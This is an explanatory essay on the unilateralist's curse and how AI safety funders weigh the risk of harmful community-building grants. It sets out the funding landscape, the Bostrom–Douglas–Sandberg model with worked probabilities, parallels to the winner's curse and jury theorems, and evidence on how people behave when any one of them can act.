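# The unilateralist's curse and the screening of AI safety community projects for harm

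## AI safety community projects, small grants and the worry about harm

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including human extinction. Philanthropists supply much of its money. Some of that money pays for community building, which brings people into the field or supports them there through projects such as local groups, courses, events and outreach. Most community projects are cheap, and nearly anyone can start one, but some funders reject applications because they think the project might damage the field. They often cite the unilateralist's curse, an idea from philosophy about what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can start something alone.

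### What community building consists of

The AI safety field began in a small circle that still shapes it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to two research institutes: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in Oxford. The rationalists, a community devoted to clearer reasoning that met on the blog LessWrong, grew up around these institutes. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, followed later. Campos and Schiff describe the result as a project led by elites that gets little public attention, unlike the mass movements on climate or animal welfare. Community building largely aims to widen that circle,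 and many newcomers first encounter the field through a single group, course or video.

A university group is the simplest case. A few students organise weekly readings and discussions, occasionally invite a speaker, and point keen members towards longer programmes. The costs are food, books and perhaps some pay for the organisers.

Introductory courses serve a similar purpose for more people. BlueDot Impact began in 2022 as a training organisation. Its online courses had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Some of those people now work at the United Nations and at major AI companies.

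Video and film projects are aimed at the general public. In August and September 2025, three people gave a total of about $11,000 to a planned TikTok channel on AI safety meant to reach ten million viewers. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record from a website where projects publicly ask for money, lists these grants. It also lists $100,000 for a feature film about "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of their societies step by step as AI takes over their roles.

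Other projects try to reach people with influence over AI, mainly machine learning researchers and policymakers. Apart Research, which helps technical people in more than 26 countries publish safety research, received $115,000 from four donors on Manifund. One of them, Richard Ngo, gave $100,000 and argued that hands-on experimentation is probably the best form of outreach. A $10,000 grant funded a "targeted persuasion campaign" for an AI treaty between the United States and China.

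Funders also use the terms "field-building" and "capacity building", and they define them loosely. Coefficient Giving counts BlueDot's courses as capacity building, along with PhD scholarships and MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with expert mentors. The worry about harm mostly concerns public-facing projects, which represent the field to outsiders.

### Who pays

The table lists the main funders of such work. Most of its figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on November 1, 2026, and many are estimates. The totals cover all of each funder's AI safety giving, not only its grants for community building.

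| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | $12,000 to $160 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | about $390,000 on average in 2025 |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11 million | $100 to $200,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | up to $500,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | typically $10,000 to $150,000 |

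Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the dominant funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It makes most of its AI grants through its *Navigating Transformative AI* fund and lists capacity building as one of the fund's four kinds of work. It also has a standing call for proposals for training programmes, events, groups and media.

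The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and since 2026 also for Moskovitz. Its main rounds rely on a dozen part-time recommenders. The fund expected its 2025 round to total $34.92 million (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). Outside the main rounds, about 40 "Speculators", each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, approve faster grants.

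Manifund's distinctive method is regranting, in which it gives several individuals their own budgets and each can make grants alone. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025 (Manifund, *Regranting in 2026*, 2026), and Manifund (2025) described their budgets as $100,000 or more each. Many regrantors work at AI companies or safety organisations and make grants in their spare time.

The Long-Term Future Fund was for years the best-known source of small grants. According to EA Funds, which housed it, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million. It closed in August 2026. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes its replacement as a home for early-stage projects, and the new fund rarely makes grants above $300,000. BlueDot has meanwhile become a large funder by number of grants, with 1,276 made by November 1, 2026, for a total of $9.15 million,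 or about $7,200 each. It takes five days on average to decide on its "rapid grants" of up to $20,000.

A small grant is typically thousands to low hundreds of thousands of dollars, given to an individual or a new project. Applicants for grants of this size also have the most funders to ask. A project that needs $20 million must persuade one of a few large institutions, but one that needs $10,000 can try BlueDot, the Transformative AI Fund, the Speculators and the regrantors in turn, and a single yes may be enough. Any of the three people who backed the TikTok channel could have paid the whole $11,000 from a typical budget.

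The number of people who can approve such grants has grown quickly. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund described itself as almost the only organisation serving early-stage applicants at scale, since most major funders would not consider requests below the hundreds of thousands. By August 2026 one of its managers, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, gave the arrival of other high-volume grantmakers as one reason for closing the fund. More grantmakers may follow. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give.

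### Projects that fail and projects that do harm

Funders of new projects expect most of them to fail. EA Funds calls its new fund "tolerant of failure" and warns donors that most grants will return little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, then a new research group, which later merged into an organisation that won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund values its early stake at $7.6 million by treating it like a share in a start-up. That is more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting. The valuation reflects the money Timaeus went on to attract, which is at best a rough guide to the good it did. Still, the example shows why a funder with one such success can accept many failures.

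This reasoning holds only if the worst a grant can do is nothing. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $25,000. Nine achieve nothing and the tenth does $2 million worth of good, so the funder comes out $1.75 million ahead. Now suppose that one of the nine instead does damage that would take $3 million worth of good to offset. The ten grants then leave the world $1.25 million worse off. These figures are invented, but they show that the size of a grant limits how much money the funder can lose without limiting how much damage the grant can do. A $10,000 campaign that offends the officials it means to persuade could do the field far more than $10,000 worth of damage.

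Downside risk is the chance that a project leaves the world worse off than if it had not happened, beyond the money and time it wastes. A project is net-negative if its expected harms, weighted by probability, exceed its expected benefits, weighted the same way. Nearly every project that deals with the public carries some downside risk, but most are probably not net-negative. If a video series has a 90% chance of doing $100,000 worth of good and a 10% chance of doing $500,000 worth of harm, its expected value, ignoring the cost of the grant, is $90,000 minus $50,000, or $40,000, and a funder should welcome it. If the possible harm is $1.5 million instead, the expected value falls to minus $60,000 and the series is net-negative, even though it still has a 90% chance of doing good.

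That last feature makes refusals hard to defend. Anyone who imagines the second series going ahead will usually think that a funder who turned it down blocked something good. Funding a harmful project is also a hard mistake to see. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the dangers the field worries about lie in the future and cannot yet be studied, which limits feedback on which strategies work. If a clumsy film made a few legislators less willing to listen, people might never connect the two.

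When a project fails, the funder loses money and the grantee loses some months, but both accepted that risk. If a project damages the field's reputation, it harms researchers and organisations that had no say in the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund took pride in tolerating controversy, but it accepted an obligation to the wider community and tried to avoid passing reputational risks on to it.

### The unilateralist's curse

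The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful initiative to go ahead too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can start it on their own judgement. For example, if twelve colleagues are planning a surprise party and one decides that the guest of honour would rather know, that person can tell the guest and end the surprise, even if the other eleven disagree.

Nobody in the example is malicious or even careless. The colleague who talks has made a different guess about what the guest would like, and with twelve people guessing, at least one is fairly likely to guess wrong. Similarly, if ten funders consider a small grant for the same doubtful project and nine decline, the project goes ahead on the judgement of the tenth, who may have overestimated it.

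Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem in a 2013 working paper. The journal *Social Epistemology* published their article, *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity*, in 2016. The term came from the same Oxford circle as much of AI safety. Part of its spread can be traced through the reading list of the EA Wiki, a reference work on effective altruism. In 2017 Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel wrote an essay for the Centre for Effective Altruism on decisions that are hard to reverse. In 2018 Gregory Lewis applied the term in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. By January 2020 the term was familiar enough for Linchuan Zhang, later a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, to write on the Effective Altruism Forum about problems with how people framed it.

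The early examples of the unilateralist's curse were cases where one act could do enormous and lasting damage. The EA Wiki mentions leaks about weapons technology, a single country's decision to cool the climate by geoengineering, and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Funders who cite the curse over a video channel or a student society are applying the argument to projects whose possible harms are smaller, vaguer and mostly reputational. Much of the disagreement is about whether the argument still holds for such projects.

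### The dispute over caution

Some funders see refusing risky projects as part of their job. In *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, accepts responsibility for the grants' effects and reserves the right to decline any grant whose downside risks outweigh its benefits. It expects to do so more often if events around AI grow more chaotic. On this view, funders should consider a project's possible harms as well as its chance of success, and each funder's restraint matters more because applicants can easily find another funder.

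Others think restraint does more harm than it prevents. In its 2024 appeal for donations, the Long-Term Future Fund complained that many funders were too sensitive about public relations to support controversial work, and argued that its greater tolerance for such risk let it back projects of higher expected value. When the fund closed, the manager who wrote the announcement recalled that a meaningful share of the most exciting grants had been legally complex or had created reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's parent charity. Over time, the manager had narrowed the range of grants to consider to fit the charity's constraints. This is one person's account, the manager also called the charity's position reasonable, and some of the friction was over legal matters, but it does show a funder passing over work it wanted to support.

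Defenders of quick, independent grants can also point to successful work that began with small grants. In 2023, a Manifund regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund chose that example from among its best results, so it doesn't show how often refusing a grant prevents a similar success. No one has counted the harmful projects that refusals have prevented, either. Both camps agree that community projects can do harm and that funders can be too timid. They disagree about which happens more often, and so about whether caution based on the unilateralist's curse protects the field or mostly keeps useful work from starting.

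## Why the most optimistic judge decides

When any one funder can start a project, whether it goes ahead depends only on the group's highest estimate of its value, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues described this in a short mathematical model in 2016, which can be used to calculate how quickly the risk grows as more people gain the power to start a harmful project, and how much more cautious each would have to be to compensate.

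### The model

Suppose N agents share the goal of serving the common good, and each can start the same project alone. The project has a true value, V*, which is the same whoever starts it. V* is positive if the project would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. No agent can observe V*, so each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent, so one agent's error doesn't help predict another's. An agent starts the project if its estimate is above zero and otherwise does nothing.

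When a project is harmful, V* is below zero, and an agent declines it whenever the error in their estimate is smaller than −V*. If V* is −1, for example, an agent with an error of +0.7 estimates the value at −0.3 and declines, while an agent with an error of +1.2 estimates it at +0.2 and goes ahead.

Let F(x) stand for the probability that an error is smaller than x. Each agent then declines with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N agents decline is that probability multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V*)^N. The project goes ahead in every other case, so the chance that at least one agent acts is:

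P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose several funders assess a video series that would do $100,000 of net harm. Their estimates are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of $100,000, so about two-thirds fall within $100,000 of it. In units of $100,000, V* is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, the values Bostrom and colleagues use in their main illustration.

A lone funder would correctly decline the series 84% of the time and mistakenly fund it 16% of the time. With two funders, the chance that both decline is 0.84 times 0.84, or about 71%, so the series is funded 29% of the time. The middle column of the table continues the calculation for more funders. The outer columns repeat it for a project half as harmful and one twice as harmful.

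| Agents able to act | Chance it goes ahead, V* = −0.5 | Chance it goes ahead, V* = −1 | Chance it goes ahead, V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 49.9% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

According to the 2016 paper, the harmful project becomes more likely than not with "just four agents". The exact probability with four is slightly under 50%, so it takes five, but this slip doesn't affect the argument.

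Badly harmful projects are much less likely to get through. When the harm is twice the size of a typical error, ten funders who each decide alone still stop the project about four times in five. When the harm is half the size of a typical error, they almost never stop it. These chances depend only on the ratio of the harm to the typical error. If the funders' estimates of the video series were typically off by $200,000 instead of $100,000, the chances in the left-hand column would apply, even though the series would be no more harmful. So the curse mainly lets through projects that are mildly harmful, or whose effects are very hard to judge.

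As the number of agents grows, the chance that at least one of them acts approaches 100%, unless the project is so bad that no agent could make a large enough mistake to approve it. If the agents' errors follow a bell curve, there is no limit to how large a mistake can be, though very large ones are extremely rare.

The curse also arises when each judgment is simply right or wrong, rather than spread along a bell curve. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that may have minds, gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a difficult decision correctly 90% of the time. If any of them can act alone, the chance that none makes a harmful mistake is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, which is much lower than the 90% for a single organisation. Cutting each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3% would raise the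 group's chance to about 74%.

Having many independent funders helps when a project is good. If V* is +1, a lone funder wrongly declines 16% of the time. With five funders, the project goes without money only if all five make that mistake, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. This is a real argument for having many funders, although the same arrangement gives poor protection against funding something harmful.

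### Auctions and juries

Economists knew a version of this problem long before 2013. UNSW's *Dissecting the Nobel* (2020) recounts that in the early 1970s, three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, noticed that companies winning auctions for American oil leases were earning surprisingly low returns. The company with the most optimistic estimate of the oil in the ground won the auction, but the true amount was probably closer to the average estimate, so winners tended to overpay. This pattern became known as the winner's curse.

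The overestimate grows with the number of bidders. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of two estimates is too high by 0.56 on average, the highest of four by 1.03 and the highest of ten by 1.54. This explains the table's middle column. With four agents, the most optimistic one typically overestimates a project's value by about 1, which is about enough to make a project worth −1 look harmless.

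The economist Robert Wilson worked out how a sensible bidder should respond to the winner's curse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), illustrates his result with several dealers bidding for a raw diamond that has the same resale value for all of them. A dealer who wins learns that every other dealer thought the stone was worth less. Anticipating this, a rational dealer bids below their best estimate, and further below it when the stone's value is more uncertain.

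Wilson's fellow laureate Paul Milgrom showed that the auction's format matters too. In an English auction, bidders can learn from seeing rivals drop out as the price rises. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts, so the winner learns nothing about the others' views before committing, and the winner's curse is worse. A funder who approves a grant without knowing who has already declined it is in much the same position as the Dutch bidder.

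An oil company that overbids loses its own money, whereas most of the damage from a harmful grant falls on other people. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a reply to the paper, Armstrong (2016) accepts the parallel between the two curses and says that agents who could act alone should lower their estimates as bidders do. He calls the argument true but questions how often it matters in practice.

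The Marquis de Condorcet's well-known 1785 result about juries seems to suggest the opposite. It concerns a group choosing between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then increases as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. A similar result holds for numerical estimates. If they are independent and correct on average, the mean of a large group's estimates comes very close to the truth.

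Both results can apply to the same people. Suppose five funders are considering the harmful video series. If a majority must approve the grant, the series is funded about 3% of the time. If the five average their estimates and act on the result, it is funded about 1% of the time. If any of them can approve it alone, it is funded 58% of the time. The funders have the same information and judgement in all three cases. A larger group has more knowledge to draw on, but when any member can approve the grant, the most favourable opinion alone determines the outcome.

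### Good motives and unbiased estimates do not help

As with the surprise party, the result doesn't depend on anyone being selfish. One of the paper's real examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an extraordinarily powerful explosion. At first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether speaking up was a mistake. Either way, Rotblat was trying to do the right thing and had to rely on an uncertain estimate.

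The curse would exist even without self-interest. Self-interest would add a separate problem, because a project can benefit the person who starts it while harming everyone else.

The estimates don't have to lean towards optimism either. In the model, each agent is as likely to guess too low as too high, and the group leans towards action only because the highest guess decides. If agents are also optimistic by temperament, a seriously harmful project may win backing even when only one agent is judging it, but *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper that preceded the article, treats that as a separate problem.

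Pessimism helps, but an amount that is enough for a small group of funders can be too little for a larger one. Suppose ten funders all tend to underrate projects by half a standard deviation. Each would back the video series only about 7% of the time, less than half as often as an unbiased funder. The chance that at least one of them backs it would still be about 50%, the same as with four unbiased funders.

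The curse also applies to reversible acts. If a project can be stopped or undone, the damage is usually smaller, but some of it may happen before anyone notices, and undoing the project takes money and effort. Agents who disagree may keep starting and stopping the same project at each other's expense. For example, a funder can stop paying for a video channel within months, but officials who watched it may remember it for longer.

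### How one agent can correct for the curse alone

The obvious remedy is to talk to the other agents, but under the model a careful agent could also address the problem without hearing from any of them. Wilson's rational bidder asks what the diamond would be worth if their bid won. A funder can likewise ask what a project would be worth if their decision were the decisive one.

In the model, a project either happens or doesn't, and one funder is enough to make it happen, so a funder's yes makes a difference only if everyone else has declined. The funder should therefore judge the project as though everyone else has declined, and treat those assumed refusals as evidence against it.

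Sami Petersen's *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* (2023) considers a simple case in which several scientists have discovered how to make a dangerous virus, and any of them could publish. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist gets a favourable or unfavourable impression of it that is correct with probability p. If p is 75%, a scientist with a favourable impression and no other information should be 75% confident that publishing would be good.

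Suppose five scientists each plan to follow their own impression. A scientist with a favourable impression reasons that choosing to publish will matter only if the other four have decided against it, which means they all had unfavourable impressions. One of those cancels the scientist's own favourable one. The remaining three each multiply the odds against publication by three, for odds of 27 to 1 against. The chance that publishing would be good falls from 75% to less than 4%. For n scientists, the chance is 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2)), which is below one half whenever there are three or more. A rational scientist would therefore stay silent, so following one's own impression can't be the best policy for everyone.

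Silence for everyone doesn't work either. If all five would keep quiet whatever they thought, the scientist would learn nothing about the others' impressions from their silence, so confidence would return to 75% and publishing would look right again. The stable policy is between these two: each scientist publishes on a favourable impression only some of the time. With 15 scientists and p at 75%, Petersen puts the rate at about 15%.

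By Petersen's formulas, the 15 scientists would release a harmful finding about 43% of the time even if they reasoned perfectly, compared with 99% if they all followed their impressions. Perfect reasoners would also suppress a useful finding about 18% of the time. A single scientist deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time, whether the finding was harmful or useful, so the 15 do slightly worse overall than one. A majority vote among them would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Petersen concludes that the curse as usually described applies to agents who act naively on their own judgement, but that rational agents who can't communicate still make many mistakes.

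The logic comes from research on juries. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. This is a spoiler case, because any one juror can block a conviction. A vote to convict then affects the verdict only if every other juror also votes to convict, and a juror who considers this has reason to discount private doubts. In their model, a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and adding jurors can make wrongful convictions more likely.

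Armstrong proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012) that the best rule a group of agents could all follow is also a Nash equilibrium if they have the same goals, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and can't communicate. No single agent can then improve the outcome by departing from the rule, so none has a reason to abandon it because others are holding back. Armstrong adds that the group might do better still if its members could take on different roles, for instance by leaving the decision to one of them.

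### The best common bar

Petersen's scientists have to leave the decision partly to chance because their impressions are either favourable or unfavourable, with nothing in between. Funders whose estimates fall on a scale can do better by raising the estimated value that a project must reach before they will back it.

If every agent uses a bar T, each one declines with probability F(T − V*), and the project goes ahead with probability 1 − F(T − V*)^N. Setting T to zero gives the earlier formula. To find the best bar, multiply that probability by the project's value, then average over all the values that a project might have, giving more weight to the likelier ones. With p(V) for the weight on each value V, the best common bar for N agents is the T that makes this average as large as possible:

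∫ V p(V) [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best bar for a case in which the true values of projects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors follow the same curve. The best bar is 0 for one agent, 0.54 for two and about 1 for four. For the funders, this means a lone funder should back any project with a positive estimate. If two funders could each pay, both should require an estimate of at least $54,000 worth of good, and if four could, each should require about $100,000.

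In this case, half of the variation in estimates comes from real differences between projects and half from error. A funder whose estimate is $100,000 should therefore expect the project to do only about $50,000 worth of good, before considering the other funders' estimates. If the other three estimates are all below $100,000, the expected value falls by about another $50,000, to zero. Four funders should therefore set their bar at $100,000. If they set it lower, a funder whose vote was decisive would be funding projects that do harm on average.

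A funder with estimate x should weight each possible value V* by p(V*) × f(x − V*) × F(T − V*)^(N − 1), where f measures how likely an error of a given size is. The three factors are how common projects of that value are, how well the value fits the funder's own estimate, and how likely all the other funders are to fall short of the bar, T. The working paper prints a slightly different expression, which averages over every estimate the funder might have had. That average is 1/N whatever the project's value, so a funder who followed it literally would learn nothing, and the correction works only if the funder's own estimate stays in the calculation.

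The next table compares funders who back any project they estimate to be worth more than zero with funders who use the best threshold. The harmful project is worth −$100,000 and the good one +$100,000.

| Funders | Best bar | Harmful project funded: bar of zero | Harmful project funded: best bar | Good project missed: bar of zero | Good project missed: best bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
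| 2 | $54,000 | 29% | 12% | 3% | 10% |
| 4 | $100,000 | 50% | 9% | under 0.1% | 6% |

With the higher bar, four funders miss 6% of such good projects, up from almost none, but they still make both kinds of mistake less often than a lone funder does. Averaged over all the projects in this example, one funder adds about $28,000 worth of good per proposal. Four funders add more, about $33,000, if they adjust for one another by using the right bar, but less, about $23,000, if they back anything above zero. A funder who always knew the true value would add about $40,000.

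Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could often make this calculation in practice. They offer it as only one way of following their principle of conformity, the proposal that agents become less ready to act alone. The particular values also depend on assumptions that a funder would need to check before using them.

The agents must know what projects are typically like before they look at this one. The example assumes that good and harmful projects are equally common. If the average proposal did $50,000 worth of harm, even a lone funder should require an estimated benefit above $50,000. If most proposals were good, the required estimate could be below zero.

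They must also know how many others could act. A funder who sets a bar of $100,000 because they believe three others are considering the project, when no one else is, will turn down the good project in the table half the time instead of 16% of the time. A funder who overlooks three others who are considering it will set the bar too low.

This assumes the four funders' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same mistaken report and made the same error, they would decide as one funder would, and the right bar would be zero again. If their errors are partly shared, the right bar is between zero and the bar for independent errors.

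Finally, everyone has to use the same rule. If three of the four funders keep funding anything with a positive estimate, they will pay for the harmful series about 40% of the time, no matter how strict the fourth is.

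## Whether community projects and real people fit the model

The model's figures depend on the agents sharing a goal, on any of them being able to act alone, and on there being one project whose value is the same whoever carries it out. They also depend on the agents making independent errors and each relying only on their own estimate. Community projects vary widely in how well they meet these conditions. A weekly reading group at a university hardly meets them. A first approach to policymakers in a country where nobody has yet raised severe risks from AI comes much closer, and a video campaign for a mass audience falls somewhere between.

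### Shared goals and the power to act alone

The people who might start these projects mostly share the aim of making an AI catastrophe less likely, but they often disagree about how to do it. Some think only public pressure will get governments to act, while others expect a loud campaign to make officials stop listening. The model covers this kind of disagreement because its agents share an aim and differ only in their estimates of what would serve it.

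The model doesn't cover people with different aims. If one group wants AI development halted and another wants it to go faster, a campaign that pleases one will harm the other, even if both judge its effects well. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* treats the curse as a special case of a wider problem, in which one party imposes costs on others who haven't agreed to bear them. The curse is easier to fix than the wider problem because people who want the same outcome have a reason to take each other's doubts seriously.

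One person acting alone could start any of the three projects, though what that person can achieve varies. A student needs only a room and a mailing list to start a reading group. Anyone can post a video but can't guarantee that ten million people will watch it. Few people have the contacts and speak the language needed to approach a country's ministers, so the number of agents is small, but each of them can act without anyone else's consent.

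Some projects need two willing people, as a film needs both a director and a producer. The digital minds essay extends the curse to these cases with the example of a movement for AI rights that no single advocate could start but any two could. If ten organisations are each right 90% of the time, the chance that at least one misjudges a harmful project is about 65%, but the chance that at least two do is about 26%. Requiring a second organisation therefore cuts the risk by more than half, though it is still well above the 10% for a single organisation acting alone.

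The essay also requires that the project matter a good deal to the shared goal, which the mathematical model assumes. A reading group rarely does. If it goes badly, a dozen students have a dull or off-putting term, the organiser loses some evenings, and the group can stop the following week. The essay accepts that freedom to act alone can be beneficial on balance when the downsides are small and easy to reverse, or when they fall on the person acting and everyone shares the benefits. Most reading groups meet both conditions, but a clumsy first meeting with a minister meets neither, because much of the harm falls on people who later want to talk to that minister.

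### One project or many

In the model, one agent's decision determines the outcome for everyone, but the decision to start a reading group mostly affects one campus. A poor group in Leeds doesn't stop anyone from running a good one in Lyon. Five students at the same university could be in a unilateralist situation with one another, but only over their own campus.

Video campaigns are harder to classify. Several can run at once, and a weak one usually disappears without affecting the others. But if one campaign becomes the main way the public hears about AI risk, it affects how people receive the others, and people who thought it was a bad idea can't avoid the consequences.

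The first approach to a country's policymakers can't be repeated. Whoever makes it decides for everyone else in the field when officials first hear the case and from whom. This closely resembles the surprise party example, where one guest's remark ends the surprise for everyone.

It also resembles the digital minds essay's main example. Ten organisations, all sincerely committed to preventing the mistreatment of AI systems that may have minds, consider whether to make the subject a national political issue. Nine correctly conclude that it is too early, and the tenth goes ahead. The case is difficult because waiting for better science would probably lead to better policies, but those policies might come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment.

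In cases like these, people may agree that something should happen eventually and disagree only about when. If each person acts at the moment they think best, the person with the earliest estimate acts first. Suppose four people could make the first approach to a government, and their estimates of the right moment are typically off by a year in either direction. The approach would happen about a year too early on average, for the same reason that the highest of four bids tends to be too high. With ten people, it would be about a year and a half too early. Everyone in this example is right that the government should be approached eventually, so a vote on that question would not reveal their disagreement about timing.

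### When it matters who carries the project out

Bostrom and colleagues assume that it doesn't matter who acts. This is reasonable for publishing a dangerous genome, which does the same damage whichever scientist publishes it, but unrealistic for a meeting with a minister. Officials might want to hear more after meeting a former diplomat who knows the country, but think the subject is a fad if a newcomer brings the same message.

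The digital minds essay gives reasons to expect that the people most likely to act will be less capable than others. If they were more capable, the curse would be milder. People who make more mistakes in judging projects will start harmful ones more often, and they will probably also make more mistakes in carrying them out. Similarly, the least cautious people act alone most often, and the essay suggests that the most reckless people tend to carry out projects less well.

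A numerical example shows how these effects combine. Two teams are each considering a video campaign. The careful team's campaign would do $100,000 of harm, and its estimates are typically off by $50,000. The careless team's campaign would do $200,000 of harm, and its estimates are typically off by $200,000. If each team backs anything it expects to do good, the careful team goes ahead about 2% of the time and the careless team about 16%. The careless team's campaign is twice as harmful but about seven times as likely to happen, because that team's errors are four times as large. The averages used in the basic model would understate the expected damage here.

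Differences in skill can also make going ahead more reasonable. If nine researchers decide against making a film because they know nothing about film-making, their decisions give a professional director very little evidence about whether a good film would help. Each of the ten is judging a different film, the one they would make. The director should worry more if other directors have turned down the same idea.

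This problem is much smaller for funders. Five funders who read the same application are judging one team and one plan, and the outcome is largely the same whichever of them pays. So the assumption that it doesn't matter who acts fits funders deciding whether to fund a project better than it fits people deciding whether to start one.

### Errors that people share

The model's condition that people's errors are independent may be its least realistic. People in AI safety often read the same essays, take the same courses and ask the same few experts for advice. If an influential report overstates how well short videos change minds, everyone who relies on it will overestimate the same video campaign.

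Agents who all make the same error reach the same decision, so adding more of them adds no risk. For a project with V* = −1, the chance that at least one of five agents approves it is 16% if they all make the same error and 58% if their errors are independent. If their errors are partly shared, the chance is between those two figures.

To see where, split each agent's error into a part common to everyone and a private part, and let ρ be the fraction of the variance that comes from the common part:

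error = √ρ × common part + √(1 − ρ) × private part

Both parts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each agent is as accurate as before. When ρ is one half, the chance that at least one of the five approves the project is about 41%, roughly the same as for three agents with independent errors. When ρ is four-fifths, the chance falls to about 30%. A group of five agents with a lot in common can therefore still be nearly twice as likely as a single agent to let a harmful project through.

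Nobody has measured ρ for funders of community projects, and it probably varies with the question. Funders who share a view of how the public responds to warnings about AI will tend to make similar mistakes about a video campaign. The effects of a first approach to a government may depend more on details of local politics, and people who know different officials could misjudge them in quite different ways.

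Shared errors reduce the curse without improving anyone's judgement. If one of the five like-minded agents is wrong, they all are, so nobody objects. They also lose the main benefit of having several funders. With identical errors, they would wrongly reject a good project worth +1 in 16% of cases, whereas five independent funders would almost never all reject it.

Talking to each other also links people's estimates, which affects the last condition, that each agent decides using only their own estimate. Someone planning a reading group will often ask an existing organiser for advice, and someone planning to approach a minister has even more reason to. According to the digital minds essay, organisations in its small field already coordinate to some extent, but they will probably coordinate less as the field grows, because more people are harder to coordinate. AI safety grantmakers could also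 coordinate less as their number rises.

### When many attempts are a gift

Acting alone sometimes helps everyone, which some effective altruists call the "unilateralist's gift". For example, a programmer can release a new tool as open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, without asking permission. People can adopt the tool if it's better than what they have and ignore it otherwise, so a worse tool can't easily harm them.

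The mathematics of the gift is almost the same as that of the curse. The curse depends on the highest of several estimates, while the gift depends on the highest actual quality, because users try several versions and keep the best. If the quality of introductory AI safety courses follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. More people acting alone makes the best course better, as long as users can recognise it and the failures do little harm.

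Reading groups come close to this. An organiser who finds a good set of readings can publish it for others to copy, and students can leave a bad group. A strict check on new groups would therefore have a serious drawback, since it would stop some attempts that others could learn from.

Videos only partly fit the model. Viewers ignore most bad ones, but they choose what to watch for reasons other than accuracy. An alarming and misleading video may spread further than a careful one, so the audience's choices could favour the version that people in the field most wanted to avoid. A first approach to policymakers lacks even this partial filtering, because officials can't sample ten first meetings and remember only the best.

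### What people do when any of them can act

Even when a situation fits the model, people might protect themselves from the curse by becoming more cautious. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *It Only Takes One*, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In each case, everyone who could cause an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

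People acted alone too often. They were often willing to impose an event on the whole group when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and sometimes held back even when an event looked desirable. The tendency to act too readily was usually stronger. Fear of responsibility reduced excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

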